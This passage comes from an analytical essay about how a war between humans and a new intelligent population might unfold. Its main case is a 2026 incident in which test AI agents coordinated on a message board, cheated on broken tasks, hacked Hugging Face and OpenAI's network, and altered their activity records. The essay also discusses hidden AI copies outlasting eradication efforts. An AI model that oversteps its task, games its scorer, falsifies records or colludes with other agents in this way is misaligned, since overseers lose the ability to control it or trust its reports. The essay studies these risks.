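The threshold depends on the payoffs, which are invented. If the payoff for total war against a restrained opponent were 0.38 instead of 0.3, each side would have to be more than 83% sure that the other would show restraint before doing so itself. If it were more than 0.4, restraint would never be the better choice, as in Salib and Goldstein's game. Humans might expect a payoff that high from a surprise attack on a population that had not yet scattered.

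An accident could be enough to cross the threshold. Suppose humans are 70% sure that an octopus population is holding back, and then a ferry sinks. They think the sinking had a 10% chance of happening if the octopuses were holding back and a 50% chance if they weren't. In 100 such situations, 7 ferries would sink with octopuses that were holding back and 15 with octopuses that weren't. Humans should now put the chance that the octopuses are holding back at 7 in 22, or about 32%, which makes total war look better to them. Octopuses that had nothing to do with the ferry might expect this reaction and attack first.

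### Limits that both sides would recognise

People can often coordinate without talking if one option stands out. When several people have to guess the same number above zero to win a prize, they tend to guess 1. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point, and argued that limits in war work the same way. A shoreline is a good limit because everyone can see it. An army that crosses the water and takes one mile of the mainland has no obvious reason to stop there. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought each other in Korea but left each other's territory alone.

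A limit is easier to keep if both sides could break it, because each can then answer a breach in kind. In 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that sparing an opponent's cities would give it the "strongest imaginable incentive" to spare American ones. Few limits would be so evenly balanced between humans and a new population:

| Possible limit | Octopuses | Rats | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
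| Sparing civilians | Females guarding eggs, perhaps; humans could hardly tell other non-fighters apart | Young in the nest, perhaps | Probably none, since any agent might be able to fight |
| Sparing cities | A few clusters of dens | Their homes are inside human cities | Data centres, though some are inside human cities |
| Stopping at a border | The waterline | No clear line | None while they run on computers all over the world |
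| Keeping prisoners alive | Humans could keep octopuses in tanks, but octopuses would have nowhere to keep a human | Humans could cage rats, but not the reverse | Humans could pause an agent instead of deleting it |

A war with octopuses would have the best natural limit on escalation. Neither side can live where the other does, so both might understand a rule against attacking across the waterline. But fishing would break this rule every day. If humans insisted on fishing, they would need a less obvious boundary, which the octopuses might not recognise without a treaty.

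Goldstein expects a war with AI to have almost none of the familiar limits. A ban on biological weapons, for example, would protect humans but be of no benefit to a computer. He fears that the war would escalate towards total war. This may be too pessimistic, because new limits could emerge, such as humans never deleting the last copy of an agent. But humans can't be paused or restored, so the two sides would still have no equivalent way to retaliate if the other broke a limit.

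One remedy he discusses is for both sides to publish "price lists", an idea the physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1955. A list might name, for each human city, a group of computers that humans would destroy if AIs attacked that city. But the attack would kill the city's people, while AIs with copies elsewhere might lose little when the computers were destroyed.

Sparing civilians is a relatively new norm even in wars between humans, according to ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, December 8, 2023*, a post on a historian's blog. In the oldest kind of warfare, civilians were often the main target, because the aim was to make a rival group move away. Humans who wanted octopuses out of a harbour would have the same aim.

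### From one killing to collective punishment

A single killing can escalate into much wider violence when one side can't find the killer and punishes whoever is nearby. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) describes what happened at Liakhovo, a Russian village under German occupation in 1941. The village elder, with some villagers and German soldiers, robbed a base of Soviet partisans. The partisans demanded everything back. The elder promised to return it but tried to hide instead, and the partisans caught and killed him. The Germans sent soldiers, the partisans destroyed a convoy with seven men, and the Germans then razed the village with tanks.

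The number of partisan bands in the region later rose from 39 to 74. Lyall points out that existing bands had split up because German violence had made it dangerous to gather in large groups, so the increase doesn't show that reprisals create enemies. The historian who studied the region concluded that repression had held partisan violence down until autumn 1943, when the war was turning against Germany.

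Reprisals can grow even when each side wants only to match the harm it has suffered. Suppose each side exaggerates its own losses by half. One death then leads to a reprisal that kills 1.5 people on average, and the tenth reprisal kills about 58. If each side instead did only 80% as much harm as it had suffered, the feud would fade out after about five deaths in total. Small differences in how each side counts its losses could therefore determine whether a feud ends or becomes a war.

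Punishment becomes collective when it deprives a whole community of food, water and shelter. In 1964 Roger Trinquier, a French colonel who advised on the wars in Vietnam and Algeria, wrote that troops should destroy or remove everything guerrillas could use, including crops and houses. De Waal quotes him in *From the Colonial War Handbooks* as saying that they should leave an area "empty of all resources and absolutely uninhabitable".

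A colonial army could destroy its opponents' food and then go home. Humans who emptied a bay of fish to starve its octopuses would lose their own catch, and people can't ruin the food that rats eat in a city without ruining much of their own. If octopuses retaliated by damaging a coastal town's water supply, they would lose nothing they needed, since they don't drink from it.

Humans and AI agents both need electricity, which gives each side a reason to leave the grid alone. Sparing the grid could work as a focal point, but only while both sides depend on it. If hospitals can run without the grid, people will be less afraid of an attack on it, but they will also find it easier to cut the agents' power. If the agents had their own power stations, they would no longer have this reason to spare everyone else's.

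### When governments kill the people around guerrillas

*Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found strong evidence that governments often used mass killing as a calculated strategy against major guerrilla movements. The title comes from Mao Zedong's comparison of guerrillas to fish and the people to the sea they swim in. Guerrillas are hard to find, but they often depend on civilians for supplies. Valentino calls these civilian supporters "virtually defenseless and impossible to conceal" (*Political Violence Thought of the Week*, Political Violence at a Glance, 2012).

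*Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) notes that Valentino and his co-authors found mass killing of civilians was more common when guerrillas posed a greater military threat to the state. A hidden population that fought well could therefore put its noncombatants in more danger.

*Civilized Barbarism* objects that the 147 wars mix colonial wars with other kinds, although colonial rulers may have had their own reasons for killing civilians. Humans might treat a newly intelligent population more like colonial subjects than fellow citizens. In that case, contempt or a desire for land could lead to mass killing even if military strategy didn't.

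Octopus fighters and their supporters would be the same species living in the same water, so destroying the fighters' base of support would mean trying to eradicate octopuses. Some of the AI agents' supporters would be human, because people and companies would be running the agents and paying for their computers. A government would have to act against its own citizens to cut off this support. That might restrain a democracy, but many governments in guerrilla wars have been willing to kill their own citizens.

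### Whether indiscriminate force works

Researchers distinguish selective violence, which targets people an army suspects, from indiscriminate violence, which hits everyone in a place or group. Selective violence gives people a reason to stay out of a rebellion. If bombs fall on a whole village, staying out gives no protection, and people may be safer with the rebels, who know how to hide.

Humans can hardly tell one octopus from another, so almost any attack on octopuses would be indiscriminate, even if humans wanted to punish only the guilty. AI agents might be easier to tell apart, because records of their activity could show which one did what.

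Lyall tested the effect of indiscriminate force in Chechnya, where Russia fought separatist rebels. Between 2000 and 2005, two Russian bases shelled villages partly at random. One fired at random times to make it dangerous for rebels to move around, and much of the other's shelling was accidental or done by drunk soldiers. Lyall could therefore compare 73 shelled villages with 74 similar unshelled ones. He matched each of 159 artillery strikes with a similar unshelled village and counted rebel attacks for 90 days before and after.

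| | Average attacks in the 90 days before | Average attacks in the 90 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| Similar villages without shelling | 2.15 | 2.05 |

Attacks fell by about 24% more in the shelled villages than expected from the trend elsewhere. Lyall found no sign that the rebels had moved their attacks to neighbouring villages. He suggests that villagers may have blamed the rebels for provoking the shelling and pressed them to stop attacking.

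The shelling killed at least 265 people. Lyall estimates that the drop in attacks saved about 71 soldiers and pro-Russian militiamen, so almost four villagers died for each fighter saved. He calls such attacks morally abhorrent and notes that they are war crimes. A contributor to the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva doubts that the shelling was truly random. If it wasn't, the shelled villages may have differed from the others in some way that Lyall couldn't measure.

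Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas found the opposite in Vietnam. They used American records from the second half of 1969 that showed where bombs fell and which side controlled each of more than 10,000 hamlets. Of the hamlets that the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, fully controlled in July, 74% of those that American aircraft bombed in September were still under full Viet Cong control in December, compared with 51% of those they did not bomb that month.

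Kocher and colleagues found that American bombing shifted control of hamlets towards the Viet Cong. Aircraft mostly bombed places where the Viet Cong were strong, so the bombed hamlets might have stayed in their hands anyway. The researchers therefore compared hamlets that had started under the same degree of control, and also allowed for who controlled the surrounding district. Dell and Querubin similarly found that bombing made the insurgents more active and weakened local government. They compared almost identical hamlets, some of which were more likely to be bombed because of rounding in the formula the military used to choose targets.

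One reason for the disagreement may be what the researchers measured. Lyall counted attacks, but rebels who fully control a village have no one there to attack, so attacks can fall because the rebels are winning or because they are losing. The rebels' organisation may matter too. Most Chechen groups belonged to a single village, so their neighbours had some influence over them. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and help from North Vietnam, so one frightened village could do little to change their plans.

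If this explanation is right, indiscriminate force would work badly against AI agents that took instructions from somewhere else. It might work better against small, separate groups of octopuses, but only if other octopuses in the harbour could identify the attackers and influence them, and solitary animals might not have that influence.

Zhukov (2023) offers a way to reconcile the findings. He argues that some repression provokes more rebellion, but that beyond a certain level the rebels lose people faster than they can replace them, and civilians decide that supporting the government is safer. His evidence comes from Chechnya and from comparisons between countries. The Chechen data include 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence between 2000 and 2012, according to Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace, Part II*.

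The threshold resembles the removal rate that an eradication campaign has to exceed, except that attacks bring the other side new recruits. Nobody would know the threshold for a new population in advance. Humans who used too little force would face a larger rebellion, and might conclude that they only needed to use more. A limited war could therefore become total even if nobody had intended that at the start.

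### How governments fared over whole wars

Ninety days is a short time in most insurgencies. *Paths to Victory* (2013), a study by the American research organisation RAND, covers all 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010. Its volume of new case histories includes 41 of them. By the dates given there, half lasted at least 12 years and ten lasted 25 years or more. A 12-year war would span about six generations of octopuses, and those fighting at the end would not know how it began unless earlier generations had passed on the story.

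*Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010) reports that governments won only eight of the 30 insurgencies between 1978 and 2008 in RAND's earlier study. The evidence was against both forced resettlement and escalating repression. Paul, Clarke and Grill (2012), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008*, concluded that repression "wins phases, but usually not cases". That fits Lyall's result, since shelling can reduce attacks for three months without helping to win the war.

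For the larger set of wars, RAND drew up a list of 15 good and 11 bad factors and practices, and the balance between them separated every government win from every loss (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013, *Counterinsurgency Scorecard*). This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the wars were already over and the researchers could know who had won when they judged what each government did well. With 26 items to choose and score, they also had many chances to find a list that fitted.

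Cutting off the insurgents' supplies seems to have been especially important. *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (The Strategist, 2013) reports that this and two other factors were present in every government win, and that no loss had all three. This pattern doesn't prove that cutting supplies caused the wins, because a government that is already winning can cut supply lines more easily.

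The statistical comparison leaves out 12 of the 71 wars. In an article also called *Paths to victory*, Paul, who led the study, explains that these governments were fighting "against the tide of history", because colonialism or apartheid was ending. Leaving them out makes sense for comparing military methods, but humans could face similar pressure if most people came to believe that intelligent octopuses had a right to their homes. A government might then have to stop fighting even if its methods were working.

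These figures don't measure the odds of eradicating a population, because a government can win a civil war without killing every insurgent. In Vietnam, American leaflets urged people to follow "70,000 compatriots" who had used a pass to return to the government's side. An eradication campaign offers no such pass, so its targets have no reason to surrender. That would make them fight longer, although humans might also use force that most governments in RAND's wars would not have used.

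### How hidden opponents survive

Russia's operation in Chechnya at first faced between 10,000 and 12,000 fighters, and by 2005 only 500 to 750 were still active. The war had tied down nearly 80,000 Russian soldiers, more than 100 for each remaining fighter. Russia had suppressed the rebels but not eradicated them. Small groups can survive against such odds if they have somewhere to hide, a refuge across a border, foreign allies or local sympathisers.

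**Concealment.** Insurgents look like the civilians around them. McNamara later acknowledged that bombing in Vietnam could hardly distinguish the Viet Cong's supporters from their opponents. AI agents could hide similarly among harmless copies of the same model, which people would want to keep using. Octopuses would stand out among humans, but they can hide and feed in the sea, whereas guerrillas often have to get food from villagers. Rats also hide near their food. Even people, who need food and warmth, can be hard to find, as the failure of Tasmania's Black Line showed.

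**Refuge.** A border protects insurgents if the army chasing them can't cross it. Octopuses could move to the coast of a country that didn't hunt them, or to waters that belong to no one. Rats can't easily travel that far without a ship. A copy of an AI agent could cross a border in minutes, and a single country that refused to shut down its data centres might be enough to save the population. But agents that needed rare, expensive hardware would have fewer countries to choose from, and other governments would know which ones to pressure.

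**Outside allies.** Allies can keep an insurgency alive, but they may later abandon it. A RAND study reported by Inside Defense, a military news service, found that losing a state sponsor cripples an insurgency and typically leads to its defeat. A government might arm octopuses to threaten a rival's harbours, as states do with the newts in Čapek's novel, or shelter AI agents because they did valuable work. Rats would have less to offer a sponsor. Octopuses could survive without a foreign ally, though they would lose access to metal and machines. Losing an ally could be fatal to AI agents if it also owned the computers they ran on.

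**Human sympathisers.** AI agents would probably have the most sympathisers, because many people would know them as colleagues or companions and could rent computers for them. Octopuses would have admirers, but few people could warn them under water. Most people dislike rats, but one sympathetic household could shelter a breeding pair. Sympathisers are also a risk, because a government can question or bribe them, or follow them to the population they are protecting.

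An AI population could also survive in a way that guerrillas can't. A rebel in the mountains has to eat every day, and someone might see him each time he goes for food. A stored copy of an AI agent doesn't have to take that risk, so it could outlast a search that went on for years.

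## AI agents as the new population

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack another company. They took only a limited amount of private data, but octopuses and rats have never organised anything like it. The attack is direct evidence of how a large group of capable non-humans can behave when it finds a way to act together.

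### How the agents organised

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breakdown of this separation to 12 May, when an agent left a note in a shared software store asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents began leaving notes, and the store became a message board. In early July, the agents' traffic made the store unusable, and OpenAI rebuilt it. The rebuild wiped the message board, which the people leading the repair didn't know existed. On 8 July, agents in a new round of tests set up another.

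Each agent in these tests had to break into a particular piece of software, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and many looked for a way to cheat.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated what happened next. They worked with Ryan Greenblatt, who devised the scheming octopus scenario. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that more than 50 agents joined the new board within a few hours and about 1,200 within five days. The agents posted over 70,000 messages and files.

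One agent became a manager and, while active, handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had work that traced back to it. The agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. "Recruiters" sought out agents with little time left and pressed them to volunteer.

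METR thinks the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. In the contests De Dreu and colleagues ran, human attackers did better once each could see what teammates had already spent. The board gave the agents a similar view of each other's work. They still got in each other's way, and one complained that others were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause.

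On 11 July an agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and posted it to the board. More than 90% of 533 agents already established there soon joined the attack.

### Why they attacked

The agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks by cheating. After reading a research paper about the test, they believed that OpenAI's automatic scorer would also check how they had found the answers. Hugging Face might hold records of other test runs, which could show them how to fool the scorer. METR concluded that learning about the scorer was the agents' main motive, ahead of stealing solutions.

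The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check their methods, so the attack did not improve their scores. In Fearon's terms, this was closer to a failure of information than to a clash of interests. A deal would have required very little of OpenAI, because the agents could have stopped if they had been able to earn credit for reporting a broken task. OpenAI has since begun rewarding models for such reports.

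Hugging Face's staff also saw little hostility. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. One agent stopped because it didn't want to cause unauthorised harm. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention any agents warning the company's staff.

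A population could therefore do serious damage even if none of its members disliked humans and some objected. The objectors would matter more if they had a way to report the others, the kind of policing Fearon and Laitin described between ethnic groups.

At least 20% of the agents also showed clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and METR found successful small-scale tampering in 96 of about 1,300 records. When agents explained themselves, they said they wanted to fool the scorer rather than people. But false records would also mislead a human investigator, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

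METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is what someone worried about war would most want to know. METR and OpenAI had agreed on the questions beforehand, but OpenAI set the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report. The three people involved had far more material than they could read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to cover whether agents would be willing to do greater harm, and that it accepts a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

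The test also made an attack more likely than ordinary use would. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards, and it later found that agents in the same test could be over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But a hundredfold reduction might not be enough if people run very many agents. Suppose one agent in 100 would attack under test conditions and one in 10,000 with the normal setup. If ten million agents worked on comparable tasks with the normal setup, 1,000 would still attack.

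### How people responded

OpenAI didn't stop the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. Agents then broke into parts of OpenAI's own network, and a security alert exposed them on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI connected them to the earlier attack, nine days after they had first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

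OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their tests. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. OpenAI believes its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

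OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the model behind most of the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning (reward-based training) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it reported on the incident on 26 August. Under its new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

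These measures amount to containment. OpenAI kept the main model's weights and went on using other models. One of these was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents had joined the attack and copied some of Hugging Face's private data to a public page. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort through the agents' records.

Humans had much less reason to escalate than they would against a population they didn't control. OpenAI ran the computers the agents worked from, so it could shut the agents down without fighting or bargaining with them. It also wanted to keep developing and selling AI models. In Čapek's novel, the newts' employers had a similar interest in keeping the newts, even after they became dangerous.

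At least one person felt some loyalty to individual agents. Commenting on LessWrong's copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader asked for the name of an agent that had refused to join, so that people could honour it. Another reader criticised the limits OpenAI had set on the inquiry and wanted something more like an air-crash investigation.

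The incident did modest damage, but it alarmed people who knew the details. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". One of the investigators agreed in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it might be the last warning shot we get.

### An exercise with a larger attack

A deadly attack by agents that nobody could switch off would be much harder for a government to deal with. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise on such an attack, held from spring 2025. The 50 players acted as senior officials advising the US president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts.

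In the first of two rounds, the players learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks had occurred around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second round was set a week later, when the government knew that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they hadn't communicated with anyone or revealed what they wanted.

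The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prevent China from making a move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If they blamed rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. If a government acted against China when it was 60% sure of China's guilt, there would be a 40% chance that it was confronting a country whose help it needed.

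OpenAI took nine days to link a real attack to its agents, which suggests that the week of uncertainty in the exercise was realistic. OpenAI also had the agents' own records, which a government might not have.

Players could agree on some steps whoever was responsible for the attacks, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they moved towards more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones. Simunovic and colleagues also found that fear made players more aggressive in their button game.

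Smith and colleagues report that many players thought the United States lacked the means to respond. It had no quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system or trace its origin, and much of the expertise was in private companies. Players wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but they didn't know which these were or whether the companies that made them could shut them down. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private line to China set up before any crisis. In one run, players pointed out that the AI might have compromised the communications they needed to organise a response.

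In all four runs, the players wanted to attack the AI once they knew it was responsible. This is weak evidence that humans would start a war with a new population, because in the story the AI had already killed people. The players asked to better understand its motives so that they could communicate with it, but the scenario included no one they could talk to. Some players thought it might be necessary to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment people needed and make the crisis worse.

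### Three ways to destroy AI agents worldwide

The players weren't sure how to attack the AI. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers behind the exercise, examined the most drastic possibilities in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes that an AI has spread or is about to spread around the world, threatens humanity, and can survive without people to maintain it. He considers three methods that the United States could conceivably use quickly and without other countries' help.

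**Electromagnetic pulse.** Nuclear explosions in space can send out a pulse that damages electronics on the ground. To work against the AI, the pulse would have to destroy enough of the equipment the AI ran on, or that equipment's power supply. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, many computers might survive, because a building with metal walls and no windows can weaken the pulse tenfold, and the large data centres that would be the main targets may offer similar protection. Vermeer thinks nobody could know how well the method worked without trying it.

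The pulse would also cripple the power grids and communications that people needed to survive and keep fighting. If the AI had shielded robots or backup copies, the attack might leave humans weaker than the AI. The attack would look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer doubts that a country could ever meet all the conditions for using this method.

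**Shutting down the internet** would have to stop the AI from copying itself to new computers and coordinating its copies. One approach would be to have the largest network companies stop directing traffic, but most of them are probably outside the United States. Another would be to shut down the central directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run it, nine of them based in the United States. But many networks keep copies of it that would work for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

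Governments could also cut the internet's physical connections. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 undersea cables, working or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but the AI could still use satellites and private lines. The shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and the armed forces. Even if it contained the AI, people would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

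**Other AI.** Vermeer describes two kinds of program that could fight the rogue AI directly. "Digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, and "hunter/killer" AI would search computers for it and delete it. Either would have to break into systems the rogue AI had taken over and keep up as it adapted. An off-switch might let humans stop the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI could find the switch and use it first. A tightly controlled hunter might be too weak to win, but a more independent one might go rogue itself. Humans could give the hunter whole data centres, which could be a large advantage over a target that had to steal computing power.

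Vermeer thinks these programs look more likely to work than the other two methods, though nobody has built them. They would also do less damage to infrastructure if they stayed under control. He suggests starting with AI tools, then cutting internet connections, and using the pulse only as a last resort. But cutting the connections would also stop the hunter programs from reaching new computers.

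All three methods could miss a copy stored on a disk in a shielded room with no network connection. The disk would survive the pulse and wouldn't need the internet, and no hunter could reach it. So the methods might suppress an AI population, but they could not guarantee eradication. Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work against an AI that had already spread worldwide, and that countries should therefore concentrate on prevention and plan a joint response before a crisis.

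Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. These would be much more useful against agents like those of July 2026, which needed people to supply their electricity and replace their hardware. Such measures would become less useful if copies of the model escaped. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that governments strengthen the protection of model weights.

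### What would count as every member

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were like a population in some ways. They divided up work, called themselves a "swarm" or "collective", and sometimes put the group's interests ahead of their own. But they showed no shared political aim. They made no demands and were trying to pass a test that humans had set them. Goldstein's theory of war concerns AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals. These agents had a harmless goal and came into conflict with people mainly because of how they pursued it.

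The agents also didn't increase their own numbers. The group grew quickly because OpenAI started more of them on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention any agent copying its own weights to an outside computer. To survive independently, an agent would have to do that, obtain suitable hardware, and keep it running without the hardware's owners noticing. Breaking into a company's servers takes some of the same skills, but it doesn't show that an agent could do the rest.

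If humans had wanted to eradicate the population behind the attack, what they had to destroy would have depended on what they counted as a member.

| Definition of a member | What happened after the attack |
|---|---|
| Each running agent in the test | Many runs ended on 12 July, and OpenAI began stopping the rest on 19 July |
| Every copy of the main model | OpenAI quarantined the weights, so the model could run again |
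| Every model that took part | GPT-5.6 Sol remained in use |
| Any agent that learned the group's methods | METR received a copy of the message board, which a new agent could read |

Eradication is easy under the first definition, and companies do something similar whenever they end a test. Under the third, it would mean destroying a product that people rely on, including the people investigating the attack. The fourth matters because the board let agents pass on what they had learned. An agent that joined late could read what others had left and continue their work, so the group's knowledge could outlast any member.

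OpenAI could also change what the agents wanted, which humans couldn't do with octopuses or rats. It is training its models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from other agents. If that works, later versions will be less likely to attack, and nobody will have to hunt down the old ones. But retraining requires access to the weights, so it wouldn't work on an escaped copy. An agent that cared about its present goals would also have a reason to resist retraining, just as it would resist deletion.

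## The damage that drastic measures do to nature and society

Planners could list in advance at least some of the damage from shutting down the internet to stop AI agents, such as failed payments and lost emergency calls. Killing off an animal can also hurt people, but often in ways nobody lists beforehand, because the animal was doing useful work that nobody paid for. Economists have studied three such losses in detail: sparrows in China, vultures in India and bats in the United States. Only the sparrows died in a deliberate campaign; a cattle drug poisoned the vultures, and a fungus killed the bats.

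### Comparing places before and after

To measure the harm done when a species disappears, researchers compare places that lost many of the animals with places that had few to lose. Comparing a country before and after the loss isn't enough, because much else changes in the same years. Suppose the death rate rises from 9 to 10.5 per 1,000 people where vultures were common, and from 10 to 11 where they were rare. Deaths where vultures were common would probably have risen by 1 per 1,000 anyway, so the researchers attribute the other 0.5 to the loss of the vultures.

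This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the loss both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the groups changed together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so. If a new policy harmed the vulture districts more, its effect would look like an effect of losing vultures. The method also measures only the gap between the groups, so it understates the harm if the places with few vultures suffered too.

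Hardly anyone counted sparrows or vultures before they vanished, so the researchers had to use maps of the birds' range or suitable habitat to estimate where they had been common.

### China's campaign against sparrows

In 1955 farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows ate grain, and he put the birds on a list of four pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Biologists objected that sparrows also eat the insects that destroy crops, and that insects can make up 70–80% of a young sparrow's diet. One of them, Zhu Xi, warned that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744 and had to bring them back after insects multiplied.

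Mao went ahead anyway. From 1958, millions of people tore down sparrows' nests, broke their eggs and banged pots to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. Some took refuge in the grounds of the Polish embassy in Beijing, which refused to let the hunters in. A crowd surrounded the embassy and drummed for two days, and the Poles then had to clear away the dead birds with shovels.

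People in China killed about two billion sparrows in two years. In March 1960, Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests to kill. The country was already in a famine that killed between 16.5 and 45 million people from 1959 to 1961. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though this is hard to confirm.

Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Campaigning for Extinction* whether the loss of the sparrows made the famine worse. They collected harvest figures from 610 rural counties and scored each county by how well its climate and landscape suit sparrows. Before the campaign, harvests followed similar trends in high- and low-scoring counties. Afterwards, a county with a score one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between counties) lost an extra 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground where locusts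 do less damage, did better in the counties that suited sparrows.

The government then made the shortage worse. It expected harvests to improve without sparrows, so it took more grain from the counties where harvests had fallen most. In 1960, when the average death rate was 34 per 1,000 people, the half of counties better suited to sparrows had about 13 more deaths per 1,000 than the other half. Frank and colleagues estimate that the eradication caused about a fifth of the crop losses during the famine and nearly two million deaths. They doubt that killing the sparrows would have caused all these deaths without the grain policy.

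The estimate of crop losses is more reliable than the estimate of deaths. When the researchers used the full range of scores instead of dividing the counties into two halves, the average rise in deaths over 1958–1961 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Calculating a national total from the gap between counties is also risky, because some of the extra grain that the government took from sparrow counties may have kept people alive elsewhere, and the total doesn't subtract those lives.

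The campaign was part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's programme of forced industrial and farm reform, which disrupted farming in many other ways. The researchers controlled for several of these, including steel production and the loss of livestock. But nobody had kept systematic records of insect outbreaks, so the claim that having fewer sparrows led to more insects rests on newspaper reports and on what biologists know about the birds.

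The campaign continued after the damage had started. In 1960 a vice-premier, Tan Zhenlin, still claimed that crop yields were growing steadily now that the sparrows were mostly gone. VoxDev, a website about development economics, describes the episode as a warning against campaigns that override scientific consensus. A government at war with a newly intelligent population would probably be even less willing to listen to scientists, since it could treat a biologist who defended octopuses as a sympathiser.

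### The collapse of India's vultures

Indian farmers used to leave most of their dead cattle to vultures, which can strip a cow to its bones in 40 minutes. India may have had more than 50 million vultures. In 1994 farmers began treating cattle with cheap versions of diclofenac, a common human painkiller whose patent had expired. Vultures that fed on a treated carcass died of kidney failure within weeks. More than 95% of India's vultures disappeared in a few years, and researchers identified the cause only in 2004.

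With the vultures gone, carcasses rotted in the open or ended up in rivers. Dogs and rats ate only some of the meat, and they spread diseases such as rabies. *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) compares death rates from 1988 to 2005 in districts where the affected vultures had been common and districts where they had been scarce. Death rates in the two groups followed the same trend until 1993 and then diverged.

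The size of the effect depends on which districts the analysis includes and how it adjusts for other trends. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Extra deaths per 1,000 people a year, 2000–2005 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 153 districts with complete records, allowing for regional trends | 1.26 | 0.89 to 1.63 |
| The same districts, allowing for each state's own trend | 0.48 | 0.17 to 0.79 |
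| 324 districts, some with gaps in their records, allowing for each state's own trend | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Urban areas of 279 districts, allowing for each state's own trend | 0.65 | 0.32 to 0.98 |

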